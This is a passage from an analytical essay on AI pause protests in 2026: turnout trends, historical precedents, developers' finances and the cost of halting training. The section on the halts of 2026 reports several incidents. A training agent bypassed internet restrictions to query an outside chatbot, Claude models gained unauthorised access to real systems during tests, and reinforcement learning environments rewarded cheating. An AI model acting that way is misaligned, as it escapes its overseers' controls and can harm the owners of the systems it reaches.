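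PauseAI UK's organiser has a theory of how the gap might close. In this theory, each person needs a certain amount of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, and these thresholds form a bell curve across the population, with a few people very easy or very hard to alarm and most in between. As AI improves, the evidence mounts and more people pass their threshold. At first, the worried share grows very quickly in proportion to its size, and then this growth slows. If the evidence rises from three standard deviations below the average threshold to two, the share grows about 17-fold, from 0.13% to 2.3%. A rise from the average to one standard deviation above it takes the share from 50% to 84%, which is less than double.

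The polls are a problem for this theory. If most people are already worried, as the polls suggest, the population is past the steep part of the curve, and further evidence can at most roughly double the number of worried people. The organiser acknowledges that concern "does not automatically translate into well-coordinated action". The theory might still hold if the curve described how much evidence it takes to make people march, which may be much more than it takes to worry them. But that amount probably also depends on whether their friends are going and whether they think marching works, and progress in AI doesn't determine either.

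### Doubling every seven months

The organiser also estimates that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled roughly every seven months, which multiplies it by about 3.3 in a year. The group's largest protest before the organiser took it on nearly full-time, in 2025, had fewer than 50 people. A year's growth at that rate would turn 50 people into about 165, close to PauseAI's half of the February march. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, because a single coalition partner can double a crowd.

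If attendance kept doubling every seven months from 300, it would reach one million after nearly twelve doublings, around the end of 2032. Many of the marchers believe they have much less time. According to Yeni Şafak, one of them told the Anadolu news agency at the November march that superintelligence could arrive in "as little as one or two years". After two years at the same doubling rate, attendance would be about 3,200.

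The organiser does not expect steady growth to be enough. In the hoped-for scenario, an AI disaster short of extinction would frighten millions of people, PauseAI UK would call a march on Westminster, and a million would come. The prime minister would then have to promise negotiations for a global pause. The organiser thinks small marches now are worth the effort because they recruit volunteers who would spread the sign-up page.

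The summer of 2026 offered a weak test of this idea. The Hugging Face break-in came to light after San Francisco's July march, and the next march held there on a Saturday, in November, was smaller. Defenders of the scenario could fairly answer that nobody died and that a company's computer systems have little to do with most people's lives. The London march in late November does not settle the matter either. The organiser had hoped for at least twice February's turnout, or more than 600 people, and the turnout of "hundreds" could mean that many or half as many.

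### Earlier movements against remote dangers

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is probably the closest precedent. In 1980 the American defence researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time, much as Stop the AI Race asks developers to pause together. Polls in the early 1980s found that about 70% of Americans supported a freeze. In June 1982 up to a million people rallied in New York, nearly 1% of the adults who supported one.

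Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) once grew at almost exactly the rate that PauseAI UK claims. Organisers estimated that its London marches drew about 80,000 people in October 1980 and 250,000 a year later, a doubling roughly every seven months. Two years after that, the figure was only about 300,000. If PauseAI UK followed the same course from its far lower base, it would reach about 1,000 marchers before growth slowed. CND also had advantages that AI protesters lack. It had existed since the 1950s, churches and trade unions backed it, and the government had announced where the new American missiles would go and roughly when.

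The school strikes for the climate grew much faster. Greta Thunberg sat alone outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. By March 2019 more than a million pupils and supporters had joined strikes worldwide, and organisers counted over seven million protesters in one week that September. The pandemic then interrupted the protests, and the movement has never regained that size. Schools helped it spread because pupils saw one another every day and could all walk out at the same hour. The students who walked out over AI in October 2026 tried something similar.

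These cases give a rough ceiling on how far AI safety protests could plausibly grow. The New York rally of 1982 and the biggest British march each drew about half of 1% of the national population or slightly less. The same share today would be about 1.7 million Americans or 350,000 Britons. That is several thousand times the size of the biggest American AI safety march and roughly a thousand times the British turnout so far. The climate strikes drew a larger share in a few places. Organisers claimed 170,000 people in New Zealand on one day in September 2019, about 3.5% of the country.

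Large protests did not guarantee success. In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution for a nuclear freeze, but the superpowers never agreed to one, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states the following year. Historians still argue over how far the movement pushed him towards the 1987 arms treaty. The marchers in all these movements were also addressing governments, and the freeze campaign did not expect its crowds to make missile manufacturers stop production.

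### The 3.5 percent claim

StopAI's target, 3.5% of the population, comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth later pointed out that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. That would be about 12 million people in the United States and 2.4 million in Britain.

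These campaigns were trying to overthrow a government or win independence. In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth called the figure a rule of thumb, warned against treating it as a target, and named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011. Most of the successful campaigns won with fewer people. It is also uncertain whether large crowds cause success, because crowds grow when a regime already looks likely to fall.

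The explanation for the pattern doesn't fit companies well. A government depends on soldiers, police and officials to carry out its orders, and enough of them may refuse when several percent of the population is in the streets, including their own relatives and neighbours. OpenAI depends instead on customers, engineers, investors and electricity, and 12 million Americans who have never paid for ChatGPT could march without depriving it of any of these. Companies would have more to fear from a much smaller number of their own employees or customers.

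A crowd that size could still persuade a government to regulate the companies, which is how PauseAI's proposed treaty would come about. New Zealand's Parliament passed a net zero carbon emissions law about six weeks after the great climate strike, although it had been considering the bill since May.

### Borrowed crowds and organised constituents

Some organisers expect to grow by joining forces with groups that already have members. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners for the October walkout, including Stop the AI Race, the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United, a large nurses' union. In Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026), David Green, an organiser in Boston, pointed to polls and growing political will. The president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association also spoke that day, calling for "educators, not ed-tech".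 The partnership shows that large organisations are willing to be listed as supporters, but two dozen people outside OpenAI is a small turnout for a walkout with 22 partners. Unions could do far more by asking their members to strike.

PauseAI UK accepts allies warily. Its organiser thinks that being known for the risks of future AI lets it grow faster than groups that campaign on present harms, and likes having a name that makes its main demand hard to water down. Pull the Plug has called its own London march for 5 December 2026. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites climate, anti-racist and trade union blocs, among others, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation. If that march draws a much bigger crowd than PauseAI UK's in November, it would be evidence that anger about present harms recruits better than fear of extinction, but little evidence about how much support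 there is for a slowdown.

Some sympathisers doubt that demonstrations can do much by themselves. David Krueger, an AI professor who runs the non-profit Evitable, spoke outside Anthropic in November but questioned whether the protests would influence its employees. IBTimes UK quoted him as saying that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher who marched in July, told the San Francisco Chronicle that demonstrations alone might not bring change but could lead people to contact their representatives. At the November rally, Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley, compared the movement to a whisper, arguing that many people whispering together make a lot of noise and that if they stop there will be silence.

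PauseAI UK's other plan needs far fewer people. The organiser imagines 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 for each member of Parliament, who would email, visit and phone their MP whenever AI came up. Twenty for each of the 650 MPs would actually be 13,000. The model is the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a congressman's phone ringing for five weeks. A group that started with 300 committed people and doubled every seven months would reach 13,000 in a little over three years, less than half the time it would need to reach a million marchers. But 300 is a generous starting point, because volunteers have to keep working between marches.

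There is some evidence that organised constituents can influence a developer on a small matter. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published a letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The organiser claims some credit, but the timing is the only evidence, and DeepMind may have planned to do this anyway. Early access is also a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

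## What the developers earn, hold and have promised to spend

A protest that costs a developer $1 million could ruin a small firm and go unnoticed at a large one, so the argument depends on how much money the developers have. The figures vary in reliability. Filed figures come from documents the company submitted to a regulator, which can punish false statements. Company-stated figures come from announcements or executives' remarks. Other figures come from press reports that cite unnamed sources.

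According to the blogger thezvi, Bloomberg reported leaked figures showing that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. (The margin is profit as a share of revenue, leaving out the cost of pay in shares and some donations.) Anthropic then filed figures of $16.96 billion and 15%, so the leak was within 1% on revenue but four percentage points too low on the margin.

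### Anthropic's prospectus

The best record for any developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Anthropic amended it on 2, 10 and 17 November. The third amendment, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November.

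Anthropic initially raised $81 billion from the sale. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the banks had also used their option to buy all 147 million extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion. Chip and cloud companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

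Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Its third-quarter revenue alone exceeded the first-half total. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year before, but growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144% to 47%. These quarterly accounts are unaudited.

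Anthropic also stated a run rate of $81 billion for the end of October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026), the company multiplies what customers owed for usage over the last 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12. For example, $6 billion of usage and $250 million of subscriptions would give $78 billion plus $3 billion, or $81 billion. Four times the third quarter's revenue is only $68 billion, so the run rate includes growth that had not yet shown up in a full quarter. It also assumes that customers will keep spending as they did in the latest month. The higher figure of $89.1 billion that circulated in late November was an analyst's forecast.

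Most of the spending is on computing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss to renting $5 billion of computing at short notice and high rates, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

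### Why the $80.7 billion loss cost so little cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue. Of that, $72.4 billion was a charge on convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments.

Suppose a start-up's shares are worth $10 each, and an investor lends it $100 for a note that converts into ten shares. If the share price rises to $50, the ten shares are worth $500 and the note is worth about the same. The start-up must then record a debt of $500 and report the extra $400 as a loss, although it has paid out no money. When the investor converts the note, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

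Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* shows that the charge has recurred every year, rising from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion the year after. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026), however, describes it as a one-time item. The charge grew because Anthropic's value did, so a large loss of this type is a sign that investors think well of the company.

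Anthropic's operating loss for the half-year was much smaller, at $693 million, and that includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. The business brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the six months, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The $80.7 billion loss therefore gives protesters no reason to expect that Anthropic is about to run out of money.

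### How long the money would last

Revenue is what customers pay, and a boycott reduces it directly. Cash determines how long a company could pay its bills if revenue fell. Valuation is the market's price for the whole company, and it affects how much the company could raise by selling more shares.

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion, so it had used less than $10 billion in about five years. Mint's *Anthropic made record $81.3bn in IPO, but where the money is going?* cites a Financial Times estimate that it has had about $250 billion since the listing, which is consistent with the filed cash plus the proceeds of the share sales.

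Against this, Anthropic has contracts to pay $900.9 billion in future years, mostly for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), which takes the total from the amendment of 10 November. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The largest contracts include about $121 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. A further $150 billion to $175 billion could fall due under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

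If Anthropic lost all its revenue and paid only its commitments, $250 billion would last roughly two and a half years. About $179 billion would remain after the first year, and the commitments from then until the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year. Paying salaries would shorten this period a little. Cancelling contracts would lengthen it, and Anthropic can drop a lease of computing power from SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027.

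In a less extreme case, revenue stays at $81 billion a year. Revenue and cash together would then come to about $594 billion by the end of 2030, which is $142 billion more than the commitments due by then. That $142 billion would have to cover salaries, the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude, and all other expenses. Anthropic could probably survive this until the end of the decade, though not comfortably.

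The contracts make Anthropic more exposed to a loss of customers than its cash suggests. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's computing bills are large and its customers can leave at any time. If they left, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the capacity it no longer needed, whereas a firm that rented computing by the month could cut its costs. The contracts also make a slowdown more expensive, because Anthropic signed them expecting to grow.

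Valuation is the least stable of these measures. At the sale price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, and about $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. Infobae contrasts a value of $1.3 trillion on 27 November with more than $2 trillion on the first day, but only the higher figure seems to include the extra shares. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the share price fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $122.18 on 3 December, which put the company's value at roughly $1.63 trillion.

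A fall of 0.46%, the average effect of a boycott in King's study, would reduce that value by about $7.5 billion. The shares gained about $140 billion on 3 December alone, so a $7.5 billion loss would be very hard to detect. It would also do little harm for now, because Anthropic has already raised its money. A low share price would matter more when the company next wanted to sell shares or pay staff with them.

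### OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has no public accounts to compare. It has filed confidentially for a listing and postponed the share sale until next year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* says that OpenAI's losses grew while Anthropic made its first operating profit. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, press reports citing unnamed sources gave a lower spending target of about $600 billion by 2030. The revenue figure is a year old, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in about that time, so OpenAI's may now be several times higher.

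Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, pay for their AI with advertising revenue. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was just over $400 billion and its net profit about $132 billion. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and publishes no such accounts of its own. If every user of Google's AI models left, Alphabet would still have its search business to pay for training new models. Alphabet also profits when its rival Anthropic succeeds, because it owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the sale price and sells it computing power.

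xAI has belonged to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. SpaceX sold shares in June at a price that valued the whole company at about $1.77 trillion, but this includes its rockets and satellite internet service, so it says little about xAI alone. SpaceX also earns money from a rival of xAI, through Anthropic's computing lease.

| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
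| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic | Run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company-stated |
| Anthropic | Cash and short-term investments, 30 September 2026 | $131.8 billion | Filed, unaudited |
| Anthropic | Cash after the listing | About $250 billion | Press estimate |
| Anthropic | Commitments to 2045 | $900.9 billion | Filed |
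| Anthropic | Market value, 3 December 2026 | About $1.63 trillion | Share price |
| OpenAI | Run rate expected for the end of 2025 | Above $20 billion | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | Commitments over eight years, as of November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Company-stated |
| OpenAI | Computing spending to 2030, as of February 2026 | About $600 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Alphabet | Revenue, 2025 | Just over $400 billion | Filed |
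| Alphabet | Cash and securities, end of 2025 | About $127 billion | Filed |
| Alphabet | Capital spending, 2025 | About $91 billion | Filed |
| Meta | Revenue, 2025 | About $201 billion | Filed |
| Meta | Cash and securities, end of 2025 | About $82 billion | Filed |
| Meta | Capital spending, 2025 | About $72 billion | Filed |
| xAI | Value of its parent, SpaceX, June 2026 | About $1.77 trillion | Share sale price |

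### A year's budget in minutes of revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. PauseAI's British branch costs about £100,000 a year, roughly $130,000, which Anthropic takes in in about a minute and Alphabet in about ten seconds. The €90,000 that PauseAI once reported having in the bank is less than a minute of Anthropic's revenue. PauseAI would start paying a public relations agency if it had €1.2 million, which is about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

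Revenue may be the wrong measure, since Anthropic spent slightly more than its third-quarter revenue. Interest is a better measure of money that comes in without effort. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, or at least $5.5 million a day. The British branch's yearly budget equals about half an hour of that interest.

The budgets also leave out unpaid work, which is most of what PauseAI has. If 100 volunteers each give five hours a week, and their time is worth $30 an hour, that adds $780,000 a year, or another six minutes of Anthropic's revenue. Under any reasonable assumption about volunteers, the total would still equal only minutes of revenue.

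### Growth in revenue and in turnout

Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march in March 2026, so there is no 2025 turnout to compare with the fourteenfold rise in Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third quarter, a factor of 3.6, while turnout at the city's Saturday protests did not grow over roughly the same period. If each march cost Anthropic the same amount, that cost fell by nearly three quarters relative to its revenue.

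Revenue growth is slowing, however. A fourteenfold rise in a year means revenue doubled every 3.2 months on average, and growth of 47% in a quarter means it doubled every 5.4 months. Jeff Pu, the analyst behind the $89.1 billion forecast, expects growth of 28% in the fourth quarter, which would mean doubling every 8.4 months. That would be slower than the growth in attendance at PauseAI UK's marches, which the group's organiser claims doubles every seven months. Even if the claim holds, attendance started so far behind that it would take decades to catch up at these rates.

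Protest turnout and Anthropic's revenue may also be linked. Anthropic's revenue grows largely because its models get better, and the organiser expects better models to alarm more people. If the organiser is right, turnout should eventually rise with revenue, though it has not yet done so in San Francisco.

### What a small budget can still do

These ratios compare each side's resources, but D depends on the damage a protest does, which can far exceed what it cost to organise. Four students with almost no money began the sit-ins that cost the Greensboro Woolworth's about $200,000.

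At the third-quarter rate, 1% of Anthropic's revenue is about $670 million a year. To cause a loss that large, a group with the British branch's budget would have to cost the company more than $5,000 for every dollar it spent. No picket outside an office comes close to that, but persuading one large customer to leave would be enough. Anthropic's five biggest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so losing one of average size would cost it about $9 million a day, roughly 70 times what the branch spends in a year.

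## What slowing development would cost a developer

Premise 3 is that slowing down would cost a developer a great deal. Protesters' demands range from a chief executive's signature to shutting down the company, so the premise is true of only some of them. The revenue a developer would lose in the first year roughly measures what each demand would cost. For a company about Anthropic's size, $70 billion is a suitable revenue run rate because it is slightly above Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

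### Pledges and evaluators

A conditional pause pledge costs a developer nothing at signing. Its expected cost is the chance that every rival joins in, multiplied by what the slowdown would then cost. If a developer puts that chance at one in fifty and expects a shared slowdown to cost it $20 billion, the pledge's expected cost is $400 million, a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue.

The nearest thing to such a pledge so far is in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, where the company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Trazzi would not count this as a commitment. The software newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", in which case it would cost Anthropic little.

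Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell short, whatever its rivals did. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Four months later, the company was willing to state a conditional version of the commitment.

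Outside evaluators also cost a developer little relative to its revenue. Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to the scheme. That is $200 million a year, or just over one day's revenue. The fee doesn't include the staff time spent on evaluations or the harm to the company if evaluators find something embarrassing. Even so, Altman promised within days that OpenAI would let in evaluators too.

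### The price of a halt

A halt in training costs a developer money because revenue stops growing during the halt, and later growth starts from a lower point. If R is today's annual run rate and G is the factor by which revenue grows in a year, revenue over the next year without a halt is R(G − 1)/ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. With R at $70 billion and G at 3, that is about $127 billion.

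Now suppose that growth stops for t years and then resumes at its old pace. The developer earns R × t during the halt and R(G^(1−t) − 1)/ln G in the rest of the year. Subtracting both from the total without a halt gives

loss = R × (G − G^(1−t)) / ln G − R × t.

For a one-month halt, t is 1/12 and 3^(11/12) is about 2.74. The first term is $16.7 billion and the second is $5.8 billion, so the loss is about $11 billion, or 8.5% of the year's revenue.

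| Length of halt | Loss if G = 1.5 | Loss if G = 3 | Loss if G = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $1.3 billion | $5.2 billion | $10.4 billion |
| One month | $2.8 billion | $10.9 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Six weeks | $3.8 billion | $14.7 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Six months | $12.5 billion | $45.8 billion | $85.2 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew by a little under half in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it by between 4 and 5 over a year. Growth of 28% a quarter, which one analyst forecast for the fourth quarter, would multiply it by 2.7 over a year. The middle and right-hand columns therefore cover current growth rates, and the left-hand column describes a company whose growth has slowed to 50% a year. A month's halt costs that company about a quarter of what it costs one that triples its revenue. When growth slows, as it eventually must, C will fall relative to revenue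 even if the protesters do nothing.

If the developer never makes up the lost month and its revenue keeps tripling, it loses a further $33 billion in the second year. Few people would expect a company of that size to triple its revenue twice more, so this figure is much less reliable than the one for the first year.

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter drew tens of thousands of signatures but no lab paused. A pause of that length would cost developers much more now because they earn so much more. It may also be more useful now. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that researchers can learn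 a lot about these problems from current models.

A permanent ban on training, with existing models still on sale, would cost about $57 billion in the first year if G is 3, and the loss would grow as the models aged. StopAI also wants governments to destroy the existing models, which would remove the whole $127 billion in the first year and nearly all of the company's value, about $1.6 trillion in early December. PauseAI's pause would last until developers knew how to build stronger models safely, so it would cost somewhere between a six-month pause and the permanent ban.

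### What the formula leaves out

The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that revenue stops growing the moment training stops. A model that finished training in June can still win customers in December. Customers who spent $100 on Claude in the year to September 2025 were spending about $900 one year later, according to The Indian Express (2026). Some of that growth came from customers finding more uses for Claude and some from better models released in between, and the figure does not separate the two. If revenue kept growing at half its usual rate through a one-month halt, the loss would fall from $10.9 billion to about $5.6 billion.

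A halt also frees computing capacity. A company as short of capacity as Anthropic was in the third quarter could use some of its training machines to serve customers and rent less from other companies.

Other effects increase the loss. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. Many of them could therefore move to a rival the next day. If customers who bring in 5% of revenue left for good after the month's halt, the loss would grow by about $5.8 billion over the rest of the year, back to $11.4 billion. The 5% is a guess, but the example shows that losing a small share of customers to rivals can double the cost of a short halt.

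Anthropic would also have to pay for idle computing, because its largest contracts require payment "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus that thezvi quotes. Most of the lost revenue would therefore be lost profit. The company owes about $5.9 billion a month under its contracts in the year to September 2027. If two thirds of that pays for training and research, as in the first half of 2026, leaving those machines idle for a month would waste nearly $4 billion. This partly overlaps with the loss above, because the training was meant to earn the later revenue.

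A developer may also gain from slowing down. If a month's halt lowers the chance of a $50 billion accident by ten percentage points, it is worth $5 billion to a company that would have to pay for the accident. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might take over much of the internet and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chief executive who believes this will put C well below the figures in the table, and may even think a halt would pay for itself.

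### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training or releases in 2026, although no rival had agreed to do the same. These episodes are the best evidence on what slowing down alone costs a developer.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model. It slowed work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited the Hugging Face break-in, the evidence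 about Astra and the speed of its own research.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. Its only figure was for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. That overhead will last much longer than the two-week pause did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout the pause. By the start of September OpenAI was about to release Astra, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. Because so much of the company's work went on, the true cost was probably far lower than the table's $5.2 billion for two weeks at threefold growth.

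The September pause was wider. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

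The shelved release is the clearest case of a developer giving up something it could have sold. OpenAI publishes no accounts that would show the loss. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model on offer and would stay ahead at least until OpenAI released its next Astra. If customers agreed, some of the sales OpenAI lost went to Anthropic.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month after finding that some of them rewarded cheating. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its revenue still rose by 144% that quarter. This is only weak evidence that the work cost Anthropic nothing, because customers were paying for models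 it had trained months before.

In the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes the training pause as plausibly much more expensive than the pause in evaluations, but neither Anthropic nor the other lab gave a figure for the cost of its pause.

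The largest sacrifice Anthropic claims to have made was holding back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending the company's record, so he had a reason to give a high estimate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out the Anthropic chief executive's plans for legislation and his company's own first steps. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety work, and more than 100 other employees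 are following, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Smaller research runs continue and will make up part of the lost time.

The table puts the cost of six weeks at $14.7 billion if growth is threefold. Investors did not react as if they expected such a loss. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85, which added nearly $100 billion to its value. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so nobody can say how much of the rise the announcement caused. The sale of shares earlier in the month is better evidence. Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and buyers who could read this still paid more than the company's proposed price range.

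Outsiders cannot easily check any of this because, according to Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But Tech Trenches accepts that something was rescheduled, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

None of these announcements gives protest as a reason. In their August statements, OpenAI and Anthropic attributed the pauses to security incidents and the growing abilities of the models. Anthropic also mentioned a letter on pacing that many of its employees signed. Amodei explained his change of mind in September by the speed at which AI now helps to build AI and by the attack on Hugging Face. A company influenced by protesters has an obvious motive not to say so, since that would invite more protest. But the incidents, unlike the marches, explain the timing of the pauses well.

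The halts were also much smaller than the protesters' demands. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that neither company's summer pause came close to what PauseAI means by a pause. In November Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in fog. After the November promise, he corrected the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

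Events in 2026 weaken premise 3 for halts of a few weeks, because two developers accepted such halts while protest was costing them almost nothing. Nothing that year showed what a six-month halt would cost, and Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company would resist one.

### Alone or together

Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, and that releasing more capable models was essential to winning customers. On thezvi's reading of the document, the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but any further slowing has to bind the whole industry. The core of its business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, because investors can sue over the ones they omit.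 Even allowing for that, Anthropic is more worried about slowing down alone than about slowing down with the rest of the industry.

In the worked example, about half of the $11.4 billion that a developer might lose by stopping alone for a month comes from customers who go to a rival. If every developer stops for the same month, those customers have no better model to go to, and the loss falls to $5.6 billion. The difference between stopping alone and stopping together would probably grow with a longer halt, since a developer that stops alone for six months might fall a generation behind.

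The same numbers show why firms do not simply agree to stop. If two developers of equal size promised each other a month's halt, one that secretly carried on would avoid the $5.6 billion loss and gain up to $5.8 billion of the other's business, so cheating would be worth up to $11.4 billion. A developer that expects the other to cheat will not stop either.

Fear of an accident can change this. If each developer thinks that a shared halt would spare it more than $11.4 billion in expected damage, and that the benefit disappears if either cheats, then both do best by stopping together, and only distrust prevents them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models such a race between two players. The model yields four outcomes: both pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader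 pauses while the laggard sprints. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be and how sure the players are that the prize exists.

A conditional pledge like the one Stop the AI Race demands is useful mainly in the third case, where it shows each developer that the others would rather stop. Protest could also move developers from the second case to the third by convincing them that the danger is greater than they had thought, which would lower C without raising D.

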